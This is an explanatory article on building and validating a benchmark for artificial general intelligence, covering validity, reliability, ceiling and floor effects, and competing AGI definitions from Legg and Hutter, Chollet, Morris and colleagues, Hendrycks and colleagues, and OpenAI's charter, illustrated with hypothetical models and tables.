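# Designing and Validating a Benchmark for Artificial General Intelligence

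## What a benchmark does and what can go wrong

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks cover one kind of work, such as translating text or repairing software. A benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI) aims to show how far AI systems have come towards handling the full range of intellectual work that people can do, and which system has come furthest. Esposito and Zhang (2026) note in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that benchmark scores also appear outside research, in press releases and regulatory filings, where few readers will look into how the test worked.

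Benchmarking began as a way to choose hardware. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the early 1960s, when buyers could compare computers by their performance on standard sample tasks. AI researchers took up the idea in the 1980s, when those working on speech recognition and machine translation adopted the Common Task Framework, with sponsorship from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and data from IBM. Every team trained its system on the same public data, attempted the same task and submitted the result to the same referee. Other fields followed, including face recognition, where a shared programme started in 1993. Before then, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), few research groups had reported results on a common set of images, and nobody could make an informed comparison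 between their methods.

### From answers to a ranking

A benchmark is made up of items, each of which is a scored task or question. A tester gives each item to a model (a trained AI program, such as the one behind a chatbot), and a grader, which can be a person, code or another model, marks the result. A scoring rule combines the marks, most simply into the share of items passed, and the models are ranked by this score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as an example. The GSM8K items are grade-school math word problems, the grader checks for an exact match with the answer key, and the percentage of correct answers is used as a measure of "multi-step mathematical reasoning".

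Grading can also go wrong. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had more decimal places. It also describes tasks in a benchmark by the evaluation group METR that told models to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions were therefore marked lower than models that ignored them. Grading is more complicated for agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

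A benchmark usually tests a model together with its harness, the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, memory, tools and limits. Anthropic makes this point about evaluating agents. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system for this reason. They acknowledge the awkward result that the model gets the credit for a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what an item measures. For example, a question about a historical event tests search rather than memory if the model can look the event up.

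### What the score stands for

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks, unlike rulers, measure abstract concepts indirectly. Such a concept is called a construct, a property that a test aims to measure but cannot observe directly. The construct for an AGI benchmark is general intelligence, but testers see only answers, moves and files.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) applies validity to an interpretation of the scores for a given use, so the same test can support one claim and fail to support another. NIST gives a typical example of a mismatch, in which a benchmark measures accuracy at answering maths problems but is used to support a claim about mathematical reasoning. The claim about accuracy needs little defence, but the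 claim about reasoning requires evidence that the model did not simply remember the answers and that the problems cover what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

The broad reading can fail because the test omits important parts of the construct, or because something unrelated to the construct affects the scores. NCME calls the first problem construct underrepresentation and the second construct-irrelevant variance. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found both. If a benchmark takes its questions from a calculator-free exam, the examiners chose the numbers to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show how well a model handles harder numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular structured format, and a model that can solve the problem may still fail because of the format. Only 53.4% of the articles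 gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the test or draws a fresh sample of items. A model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, and the items are a sample from a much larger set that the designer could have used. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) adds that researchers who test the same system independently should reach the same conclusions. Benchmark practice is worse for reliability than for validity, and only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. But reliability guarantees very little by itself, since a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is reliable but wrong.

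### Sharp differences on the wrong test

Separation is a benchmark's ability to give different models scores that differ by more than noise. A benchmark can't rank models without it, but it is easy to mistake for validity.

Suppose a designer wants to measure how well models learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. Three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, will be tested. Assume Ash is the best learner and Cedar the worst. The designer tries out three tests of 100 items each. The rules quiz has questions about published board games. The easy-games test uses newly invented, very simple games that the model has to learn by playing. The mixed-games test also uses invented games, but they range from very simple to very hard.

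| Test | Ash (best learner) | Birch | Cedar (worst learner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules quiz | 40 | 65 | 90 |
| Easy games | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed games | 75 | 55 | 30 |

The rules quiz separates the models widely, and a second run would give much the same scores. But it ranks the models in exactly the wrong order, because it rewards recall and Cedar's training data happened to contain the most rulebooks. The designer can't detect this fault from the quiz scores, and has to examine what the items require or how the models do on other tests of learning.

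The easy games have the opposite problem. Every item requires the kind of learning the designer cares about, but every model learns every game, so the test does not rank them. The scores support the claim that all three models can learn very simple games, but not that they learn equally well. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that when a leading model and a much smaller one score nearly alike on a real benchmark, either their abilities are similar or the test is not sensitive enough to detect the difference. More separation is therefore not always better, since a good test should give equal scores to equally able models. A designer who keeps only the items that separate models may end up measuring whatever those items happen to have in common.

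The field's similar terms make the confusion easy. Qian and colleagues call separation "discriminability", which sounds like discriminant validity, the evidence that a test does not merely measure some other property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks for discriminant validity by comparing how benchmarks for different concepts rank the same models. If a test of learning and a test of trivia always produce the same order, one of them may be mislabelled. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) uses the term "discriminative validity", which a benchmark lacks if a system without the target ability can pass it, as is the case with the rules quiz. Esposito and Zhang define validity as how well items discriminate among frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date, and put errors about the construct in a separate bias term. That definition may be convenient in an economic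 model, but a designer who adopted it could call the rules quiz highly valid.

### Tests that everyone passes or fails

The easy games show a ceiling effect. The models all score at the top of the scale, so their scores can't be used to tell them apart. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. If every game were so hard that no model ever learned one, Ash, Birch and Cedar would all score zero, and the benchmark couldn't be used to rank them.

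According to Esposito and Zhang, an item distinguishes models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and items that are much easier or harder contribute little. A mid-range average score can therefore hide the fact that a test's items don't distinguish models. If a test consists of fifty trivial games and fifty impossible ones, every model scores 50 out of 100, and the test still can't rank them.

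Scores at the floor may also come from faults in the test. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken, rather than the agent incapable. It recommends creating a reference solution for each task that passes the grader, which shows that the task can be solved. Very hard benchmarks need this check most, because their designers hope to see scores near zero at launch and may therefore overlook broken tasks.

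As models improve, a fixed benchmark tends to become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable but still below the ceiling, so the scores of a later generation may spread out again. Saturation is also different from matching human performance, since models can exceed the human score and still differ from one another. The achievable maximum may be below 100% because some items are faulty, and Anthropic considers a benchmark saturated once an agent passes all the solvable tasks. Scores become misleading shortly before saturation, because only the hardest items are left and a large gain in ability may add just a point or two.

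Developers can still rerun a saturated benchmark to check whether a new version of a model has lost an old ability. Akhtar and colleagues remark that if the benchmark was valid, saturation means the task can count as solved. If it was not valid, saturation shows only that models have mastered the test, and we still don't know whether they have the ability it was meant to measure.

### Why general intelligence is a hard target

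The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates to 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant machines that match or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a person in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. The term reached AI researchers separately in the early 2000s, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. They wanted a less provocative title than their provisional "Real AI", and the researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates the suggestion to "2002 or so". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's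 paper.

Goertzel liked that the term "artificial general intelligence" echoes the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He conceded that the term has weak points, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has an entirely clear idea of what intelligence means. Rival definitions of AGI are still in use.

A benchmark's items are a sample of tasks, and its designer has to decide where to get them. For machine translation, a designer can collect documents that people want translated and argue with critics about whether they are typical. In chess the task is the game, and the rules settle who has won. General intelligence has no agreed list of tasks, let alone agreed proportions in which to mix them. Raji and colleagues expected the builders of "general" benchmarks to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of cognition, but found "samples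 of convenience" put together from whatever the builders had to hand. They compare the result to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the whole wide world and devotes a room to carrots. Convenience sampling is common in narrower benchmarks too: 12.3% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed took all their items from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% took some of them from such datasets.

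*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring general intelligence. On this view, they are appropriate where the benchmark task is itself the goal, as in reading radiographs. A limited set of tasks cannot show generality, and a correct answer reveals little about its cause, because a system may have reached it by a much narrower method. This is a strong objection to declaring AGI achieved because of one test, but a weaker objection to using a test to find gaps. A system that fails at something most people can do lacks a part of human generality, however well it does elsewhere, and a finite test can show this. A designer can also choose tasks by a stated rule rather than by convenience, so that critics can dispute the rule. Burnell and colleagues do this with a list of ten mental faculties, from perception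 to social cognition, which they offer as a starting point.

### The order of decisions

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft guidance that divides an evaluator's work into three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Someone who builds an AGI benchmark from scratch has more decisions to make, and each one narrows the options for the next. The designer of the game test would first have to defend a definition under which learning new games counts as general intelligence, or as part of it. That definition governs which games the designer chooses, including how unfamiliar and how hard they should be. The designer must then set the test conditions, such as whether a model may take notes or write code, and how much time and money it may spend. Finally, the designer needs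 a rule for turning wins, losses and perhaps numbers of moves into one score or a profile of several.

Until models have been scored, no one can check whether the gaps between their scores exceed the noise, or whether leaked games or practice on similar ones produced those gaps. The last and hardest checks are whether models that learn these games well also do well on quite different tests of ability, and whether the scores predict anything about work outside the test. If the results are bad at this stage, the designer has to go back to the tasks, and sometimes to the definition.

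## Definitions of AGI that can be tested

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Someone who builds a benchmark must specify all three. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) observes that even a phrase as plain as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions. These choices largely determine whether a system counts as AGI.

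Some leading definitions of AGI measure what a system can do, others measure how efficiently it learns, and OpenAI's measures the economic value of its work.

### Success in every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most ambitious definition, which does not mention people. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The agent can work out the goal from the rewards, so nobody has to explain it. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good agent will notice when the coins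 are biased and change its guess.

The formula adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never give a total reward of more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. Υ, the weighted sum of the expected rewards over all environments in E, is the agent's universal intelligence.

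Suppose the coin game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 30. (Real descriptions would be longer, but only the difference matters.) The coin game then has a weight of about one in a thousand and chess about one in a billion, so mastering the coin game adds roughly a million times as much to the score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, therefore scores very low, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments deliberately, because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. With this weighting, an agent that follows the principle should do well on average.

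A test built on this definition would give the agent no instructions and place it in environments generated by randomly sampled computer programs, with short programs chosen more often than long ones. The test could only approximate the definition, because nobody can compute K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest with a given output requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence. Mathematicians define randomness as the absence of any regularity, although an actual test can look for only some regularities. If they defined it by the tests instead, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness,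 2011) later proposed a workable substitute for evaluating real agents.

The more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Formally, K depends on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other. This is usually harmless when measuring complexity, but the formula puts K in an exponent, so a 20-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

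Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of machine can distort scores. They describe an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, which the rules permit, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. With similar constructions, they prove that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and that the theoretical agent that is perfect under one machine can score close to the minimum under another. One could try to exclude unnatural machines, for instance by admitting only those that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

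*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) argues that the formula gives a very high weight to the simplest problems, even if researchers agree on a reference machine. A designer who used it to compare frontier models would mostly be testing them on trivial problems.

### Efficient learning

François Chollet drops the universal scale but keeps the emphasis on unfamiliar problems. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that people are specialists too. They navigate well in two dimensions but hardly at all in four, and they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms when asked to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest. A measure of intelligence therefore needs a stated scope of tasks, and Chollet argues that we can meaningfully assess intelligence only on tasks relevant to humans.

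Within that scope, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Suppose two systems with the same starting knowledge each play 20 practice levels of a game that is new to both. One then wins 15 of the next 20 levels, and the other wins five. Judging by this game alone, the first is more intelligent. If the second system reached 15 wins after a million practice levels, it would match the first in skill but not in intelligence. On this view, a high level of skill is by itself weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

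The definition has to take account of three things. Priors are the knowledge a system has before it meets the task, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from the practice, and Chollet gives a formula for it:

GD = H(S | P) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that performs well enough on the test, and P is the shortest program that does as well as possible during practice. H(S) is the length of S, measured in the same way as K above, and H(S | P) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S when given P. If S is 1,000 bits long and producing it from P takes 50 bits, the difficulty is 0.05, and the test mostly repeats the practice. If producing it takes 600 bits, the difficulty is 0.6. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly either, so a designer has to judge novelty by other means.

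A test built on this definition must use tasks that the system's developers did not know in advance, limit practice, and list the priors it assumes. Chollet takes these priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans know from birth. They cover objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The tasks should not require language, or even learned symbols such as arrows. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, grew out of these requirements.

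This definition is hard to test on frontier models because nobody can say what a model had learned beforehand. Chollet says such a test should not be used on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and a model trained on a large share of the world's text has far more. If the model does well, it may have learned quickly, or it may have been trained on many similar puzzles. The definition also leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether the whole intuitive notion reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Chollet had already conceded that other definitions may be valid and claimed only that this one is useful for research. That claim seems right, but it means that a low score shows only that a system learns poorly.

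### Levels of performance and breadth

Someone who wants a contract checked may not care how efficiently the system learned law. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that AGI should depend on what a system can do and not on the process behind it. They grade performance and generality separately. Performance has five levels above "No AI":

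| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Generality has two values, narrow and general. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is "Exceptional" but narrow. In September 2023, ChatGPT counted as "Emerging AGI" because it was competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" is the level closest to many older definitions of AGI. The comparison group changes with the task, so a system that writes English is compared only with adults who are fluent in English.

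To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve monitoring and directing one's own thinking. A test would need tasks in language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social understanding and creativity. It would also have to check whether the system can learn new skills, knows when to ask for help, and can work out what other people believe. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills "essential to generality", since developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use. They want a test to use tasks that people value in real life, even if these are hard to grade. They also want a procedure for adding new tasks, because no one can list everything a general intelligence could do.

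Morris and colleagues do not specify the tasks, what share of them a system must pass, or whether any are compulsory. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a system reaches the median of skilled adults on 70 of them. The system is a Competent AGI if "most tasks" means more than half, but is still at the Emerging level if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues expect the right figure to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities also vary across tasks.

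The split between narrow and general is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised it for treating generality as binary. Their scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has several levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. That is an improvement, but it relies even more on counting tasks, and the count depends on how tasks are divided. Translation between ten languages could be one task, or ninety if each pair and direction counts separately.

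### Profiles of human abilities

A designer can borrow a list of tasks from research on human intelligence instead of inventing one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says the debate about general intelligence in AI had taken place "largely without reference" to research on human intelligence tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds directly on that research. It defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to specify those abilities.

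The theory, named after three psychologists, is based on more than a century of data. Researchers give many people many tests and use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one test of mental rotation also tend to do well on another, the researchers infer that both draw on the same ability. The result is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individual patients now follow this scheme, openly or implicitly.

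Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from it and weight them equally. Three consist largely of what people learn at school: mathematics, general knowledge, and reading and writing. Another three concern memory, namely working memory, the storage of long-term memories and their retrieval. The remaining four are visual processing, auditory processing, speed and on-the-spot reasoning.

A test must cover all ten abilities, often with simple tasks. To check memory storage, a tester might ask for an address mentioned earlier in the day. To check retrieval, the tester might ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place, and see whether the model invents one. The tasks try to isolate each ability because a strength in one can hide a weakness in another. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories may seem to remember a project because its operators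 feed it the entire history each time. This stops working when the history becomes too long.

The paper specifies tasks and gives examples, but it does not provide a finished set of test items. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, which makes the definition hard to game but also means that graders can disagree. The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100% requires mastery of every tested area, which few graduates have. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also recommend publishing the full profile of scores because the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

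Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but they draw on cognitive science and neuroscience as well as test results. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Factual knowledge, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a separate domain, falls under memory here. Burnell and colleagues add attention and metacognition as separate faculties and leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they still want testers to measure it.

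Their main addition is a procedure for comparing systems with people. It has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and undergo checks by an independent party.
2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
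3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, and plot the ten results as a profile.

Under this approach, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. A system that scored above the sample's median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample in each. The median represents typical performance in each faculty, but few people would exceed it in all ten. If the faculties varied independently from person to person, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed, only about one person in eleven would exceed the median in all ten.

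The protocol is also still largely a plan. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues saw large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and many of the good existing tests were public. They also say that researchers have not yet established how much each faculty matters for real work.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter, as Morris and colleagues quote it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because it doesn't depend on how a system works inside, and because most tasks already have a market price that can serve as a scale. A test would need a sample of real paid work from across the economy, professionals who do the same work for comparison, and clients or experts to judge the results. The systems would have to work without step-by-step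 guidance, because the charter requires autonomy.

The word "most" is a problem again because the charter doesn't specify whether to count jobs or their economic value. An economy might have 60 clerks who earn $20,000 each and 40 specialists who earn $60,000 each. A system that outperformed all the clerks but none of the specialists would surpass humans in 60% of jobs but only a third of the value, measured by wages. The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that it does not, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

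Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, although a market may reward them indirectly, for instance in a good chief executive. A system also earns money only after someone deploys it, and laws, customs or safety worries may prevent deployment without affecting what the system can do. They therefore prefer to ask whether a system could do the work. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered treating AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. This objection works against a profit threshold, but it has less force against the charter, which requires a system to be better than humans at most kinds of valuable work.

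### Do human categories fit machines?

Several of these definitions make the doubtful assumption that what we know about human abilities also applies to AI systems. Repeating a string of digits backwards is a reasonable test of working memory in people, because they have to hold the digits in mind while rearranging them. The same task is trivial for a computer program, and we can infer little about the program's other abilities from its success. The categories of ability also come from patterns in human scores, and a model's abilities may cluster differently. Morris and colleagues warn that many psychological tests may not be valid for computers and that researchers must check them first. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition are irrelevant to AI systems, and that these systems will have abilities humans lack. Some AI systems already perceive the world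 through lidar, which measures distances with lasers.

Burnell and colleagues reply that their list describes what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. This is a good answer if the list is used only to find gaps. It does not justify inferring a broad ability from success on one task, as psychologists often do when testing people. To support that inference, a designer needs several dissimilar tasks for each ability and evidence from machines that those tasks measure the same ability.

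Breadth presents a similar problem. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects eight meanings of generality from the literature, including doing many predefined tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with data unlike the training data, and handling many types of input. A model that writes, draws and codes but needs retraining for every new kind of job can do many predefined tasks but copes badly with unfamiliar data. Chollet argues that every measure of intelligence reflects a choice about which tasks matter, so the designer should state that choice by giving each task a value. Critics can then recalculate the scores with their own values, though this doesn't settle who is right. If the ranking of models stays the same under several reasonable sets of values, the disagreement matters less.

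### The case against AGI as a target

Some researchers think that trying to define AGI is a mistake. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The first is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume that they share a goal. The second is bad science, because a claim about a vague concept is hard to refute and almost any result can be made to support it afterwards. The third is treating a definition as purely technical when it contains judgements about what is worth doing. The fourth is goals that catch on because of money or luck, and they give OpenAI's economic definition as an example. The fifth, which they call "generality debt", is putting off hard decisions about a tool's purpose because the tool is supposed to do everything. The sixth is excluding people and disciplines from setting the goals. They recommend several specific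 goals instead of a single one.

Aguilera Briones argues that better evidence about AI systems may never bring everyone to the same definition of intelligence. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as those in art and politics, stay in dispute because they both describe and praise, and intelligence seems to be at least partly like this.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also raises a practical objection. It calls the term AGI "not very useful" for policy because an AI could threaten national security and still fall short of AGI if it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. It advises governments to watch instead for specific dangerous abilities, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and autonomous AI research. Seven months later, Hendrycks and Schmidt co-authored *A Definition of AGI*. The two positions are compatible, since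 the later paper treats AGI as one milestone among several and says that dangerous systems could arrive before it. Together, the papers suggest that AGI can be worth measuring even if it is a poor trigger for regulation.

These arguments are persuasive against a single goal for the whole field, but weaker against a benchmark that states its definition, because the critics ask for that kind of specificity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Morris and colleagues avoided the illusion of consensus by discussing the disagreements openly. But a careful definition does not stop companies from treating a benchmark as one more leaderboard to climb, and Blili-Hamelin's group fears this will happen to the ARC benchmarks, with extra publicity because of the link to AGI.

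### One system, six verdicts

A hypothetical system, Oak, illustrates how much the choice of definition matters. Its training covered nearly all established office, technical and creative work, and it does this work as well as the top tenth of professionals. But on a kind of task that was not in its training, Oak hardly improves with practice, and by the next day it retains nothing it was taught.

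| Definition | Is Oak an AGI? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No threshold, but probably a low score | Oak cannot adapt to simple, unfamiliar environments |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | No threshold, but a low score | Oak's skills came from its training, not from efficient learning |
| Levels of AGI | Unclear | The rules do not say whether learning is compulsory |
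| Well-educated adult | No, with a score just under 90% | Oak stores no long-term memories |
| Ten cognitive faculties | No | Oak is far below the human median in learning |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably yes | Oak outperforms people at most existing paid work |

The result for universal intelligence assumes an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter's proof applies to any agent that a computer can run, so Oak also scores close to the maximum under some reference machine.

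Judged only by the number of tasks it does well, Oak is an "Expert AGI" under the Levels of AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on most of them. But Morris and colleagues also state that learning is essential to generality, and by that criterion Oak is not general at all. Anyone basing a benchmark on their scheme therefore has to choose between these criteria before anyone sees the scores.

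Whether Oak meets the charter's definition depends on how long the test lasts. If the benchmark consists of separate assignments that take a few hours each, Oak passes. But an employee also has to learn the names of clients, the habits of colleagues and the new accounting software. If the test were a year in a job, with no retraining by the developer, Oak might be fired within a month.

Aguilera Briones similarly used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a claim that people actually make, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels, human test theory or efficient learning, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on whether AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did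 all the scoring, and the individual verdicts are out of date because the systems have improved a great deal since then. The disagreement among the definitions does not depend on the date, and Oak shows where much of it comes from. A designer who thinks Oak should fail must include tasks that no developer could have prepared it for, and must record how its performance changes as it practises.

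## Choosing the types of task

After defining AGI, and before building the benchmark, the designer writes a test plan. It lists the abilities the benchmark will cover, the number, formats and difficulty of the items for each, and the abilities the designer has decided to leave out. Without a plan, the designer can easily end up with a convenience sample of items.

### From a definition to a list of items

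Suppose a designer adopts the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues and allots 30 items to each. "Memory" is too broad to write items for, so the designer has to divide it. Burnell and colleagues divide it into memory for facts, memory for events, memory for skills, remembering to do something at the right moment (such as buying milk when you get to the shop), and discarding outdated information. Each of these five kinds could get six items. Thirty trivia questions would fill the allotment for memory but test only memory for facts.

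Six items can contribute to a total score, but they are too few to support a claim about one kind of memory, because a single lucky answer raises the score for that kind by almost 17 percentage points. A designer who wants to report on each kind needs more items in each category or fewer categories.

Burnell and colleagues treat learning as acquiring knowledge and memory as keeping it, but they admit that testers may struggle to separate the two. One way to separate them is to teach the model an invented rule, then test the model on it immediately and again after a day or a long stretch of unrelated work. A model that fails the first test hasn't learned the rule, and one that passes the first but fails the second has forgotten it. The plan therefore has to allow for two items per rule.

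The plan should also record what it omits, so that readers can see these choices and argue with them. Burnell and colleagues, for example, leave creativity off their list of faculties because people disagree about whether a new kind of work is any good, though they include the flexible thinking that creativity requires. They also leave out a system's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks, and don't cover touch and smell in detail.

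Other omissions arise later, when designers remove faulty items. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a test made of sequences that follow written rules, started with 151 items. Only 107 were valid, because attempts to reproduce the descriptions of the other 44 gave inconsistent results. More items failed further checks, and those remaining were a biased selection from the original list. A designer should compare the final items with the plan and write replacements for any ability that has lost most of its items.

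### Five criteria for a good task

Burnell and colleagues want tasks to be targeted, held out, independently verified, varied in difficulty and varied in format.

A targeted task isolates one ability, so that a failure shows what the model lacks, but such tasks are hard to design. For example, *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests whether a model can explain which facts in a problem led it to the answer, which is a form of metacognition. If the problems are too easy, the model has little reasoning to describe, but if they are too hard, weaker models never reach the answer and the test measures reasoning instead.

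Keeping held-out items private protects them from leaking into training data but also prevents outsiders from spotting mistakes, so independent verification is especially important for a private benchmark. Burnell and colleagues want a third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

Designers can also prevent some errors when they write the items. In *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes the questions with help that the tested models do not get. For history it has the relevant Wikipedia articles, and for mathematics it writes a program that calculates the answer. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but someone still has to check that each question has only one reasonable reading.

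Difficulty here means difficulty for people. Burnell and colleagues want some tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, and some that reach the limits of human ability. Li and colleagues measure difficulty for models, as 1 minus the accuracy of the best model, so a test on which the best model scores 86% has a difficulty of 0.14. The same question can be very easy by one measure and very hard by the other, so a plan should record both.

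Testing an ability in several formats makes the results less dependent on the quirks of any one format. A designer could test planning with multiple-choice questions, an open request for a schedule, and a short game. If a model does well only on the multiple-choice questions, the answer options are probably helping it.

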